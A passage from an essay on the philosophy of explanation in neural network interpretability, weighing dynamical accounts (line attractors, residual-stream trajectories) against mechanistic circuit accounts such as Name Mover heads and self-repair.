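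The mapping requirement can be read more or less strictly. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, points out that Kaplan elsewhere requires only one variable of the model to correspond to an identifiable part, and one dependency to correspond to a causal relation. Kaplan and Craver's full statement also allows variables to correspond to properties and organisational features of a mechanism. The line attractor arguably meets this requirement, since a position on the line is a measurable property of the hidden state, words change it, and the output depends on it. An effective rank meets it less easily, because it summarises how a product of matrices stretches perturbations and doesn't correspond to anything that one layer passes to the next.

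Chemero and Silberstein argue that a dynamical model doesn't need such a mapping to explain a system, as long as it accurately describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. Ross considers this kind of defence vulnerable, because Kaplan and Craver already accept that dynamical models can predict. But the defence is stronger if "different circumstances" includes deliberate interventions. A model that predicts storms from barometer readings fails that test, because forcing the needle down doesn't bring a storm. Researchers can run this test directly on neural networks, because they can change any state at any layer.

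Ross gives a different argument that a model can explain without the mapping. Neuroscientists often reduce a neuron to two variables, one for the factors that raise its voltage and one for those that bring it back down. Neurons with different ion channels can follow the same pattern of motion in these two variables. A detailed list of one neuron's channels doesn't explain why such different neurons behave alike. Ross argues that an explanation can work by leaving out the details that make no difference, so she rejects Kaplan and Craver's further claim that a model explains more as it includes more relevant mechanistic detail. A mechanist could reply that even these two variables stand for real causes, so the model still has a minimal mapping.

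The sentiment networks fit Ross's argument well. Their equations differ, but most of them accumulate evidence along a line, which explains why they behave alike. To make a similar case for transformers, researchers would need to find models with different circuits that respond to damage in the same way, and show that a simple rule for the state predicts the response in all of them.

Barack and Krakauer (2021) argue more broadly that cognition is best explained by how the states of neural populations move and change, not by the connections between individual neurons. Fernando and Guitchounts, who cite their work, believe that circuit research repeats an early mistake of neuroscience, the search for single cells that each represent one concept. The comparison is only partly fair, because a circuit can include many parts and the directions in which they write. Neuroscientists also have a practical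 reason to study populations, since they can record only a small fraction of a brain's cells. That reason is weaker for transformers, because researchers can read and alter every number in a model with public weights. The case for population-level accounts of transformers therefore depends on whether they explain something that would remain unclear even with complete knowledge of the parts.

### Does motion determine the computation?

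Critics of dynamical accounts can object that many different computations could produce the same motion. A state that moves one step up for some words and one step down for others could be a count of opinions or of unclosed brackets. The motion also does not show which parts of the model cause it. If a layer raises a number by 1, one head may have added 1, or one head may have added 3 while another subtracted 2. Removing a head would have different effects in these cases.

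Including the inputs and the output in an account removes the ambiguity about what is being counted. Maheswaranathan and colleagues identified the line with sentiment because positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions along it and the output layer read the state's position on it. The ambiguity about parts remains. It may not matter for some questions, such as why different networks behave alike, but anyone who wants to repair or disable a behaviour needs to know which parts to change.

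*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* supports the objection with experiments. It compares programs that read a language model's internal states and pick the correct answer from several candidates. One program receives only the differences between successive layers' states. A second also receives a coarse region and a more precise direction for the state at each of six layers. After training on one benchmark of school science questions, the first averaged 63.2 per cent on the seven other reasoning benchmarks and the second averaged 75.2 per cent. With other training benchmarks, the second program led by about 7 to 10 points. Making the first program four times as wide didn't close the gap. A simple classifier that read one layer's state scored 64.1 per cent in the same comparison, so location alone wasn't enough either.

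This is good evidence that the differences are more informative when one also knows where they occur. It is weaker evidence that motion alone does not determine the computation. Adding the differences to a token's first recorded state gives every later state, so the differences omit only one vector per token. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the program the same information in a more convenient form. The study also changed nothing inside the language model, so it shows which measurements help detect an error, but not which features of the state cause it.

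More importantly, the study tests a description that leaves out location, which no full dynamical account would do. A dynamical rule assigns a movement to each state, so it needs both. In the toy layer 1 + x/2, a movement of 0.5 means little unless we know that it starts at 1 and that movements shrink as the state approaches 2. The objection is strongest against work that classifies paths by their shape, speed or number of turns and ignores where they run.

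Defenders of dynamical accounts can reply that circuit studies also miss things, because researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks. For example, in sentences about Tom and Lucy, the Name Movers seemed to be a different kind of component from their backups. Rushing and Nanda point out that on more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names too, even when nobody has removed anything. Backup heads also start copying names if they receive the state that normally enters the Name Movers. The original distinction between the two therefore partly reflected the choice of sentences.

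Self-repair also leads researchers to underestimate heads that have good backups if they judge a head's importance by how much removing it harms the output. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that normally produces it or the one that would take over if it were removed. A circuit found by removing one component at a time can miss this interaction between components and their backups.

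But none of this requires attractors or flows. Researchers corrected the account of the Name Movers by studying the same heads on more text and by moving states between them, which are standard methods of circuit research. To show that circuits miss a collective effect in principle, someone would have to find a response that a simple rule for the whole state predicts on new inputs but a circuit tested just as widely fails to predict.
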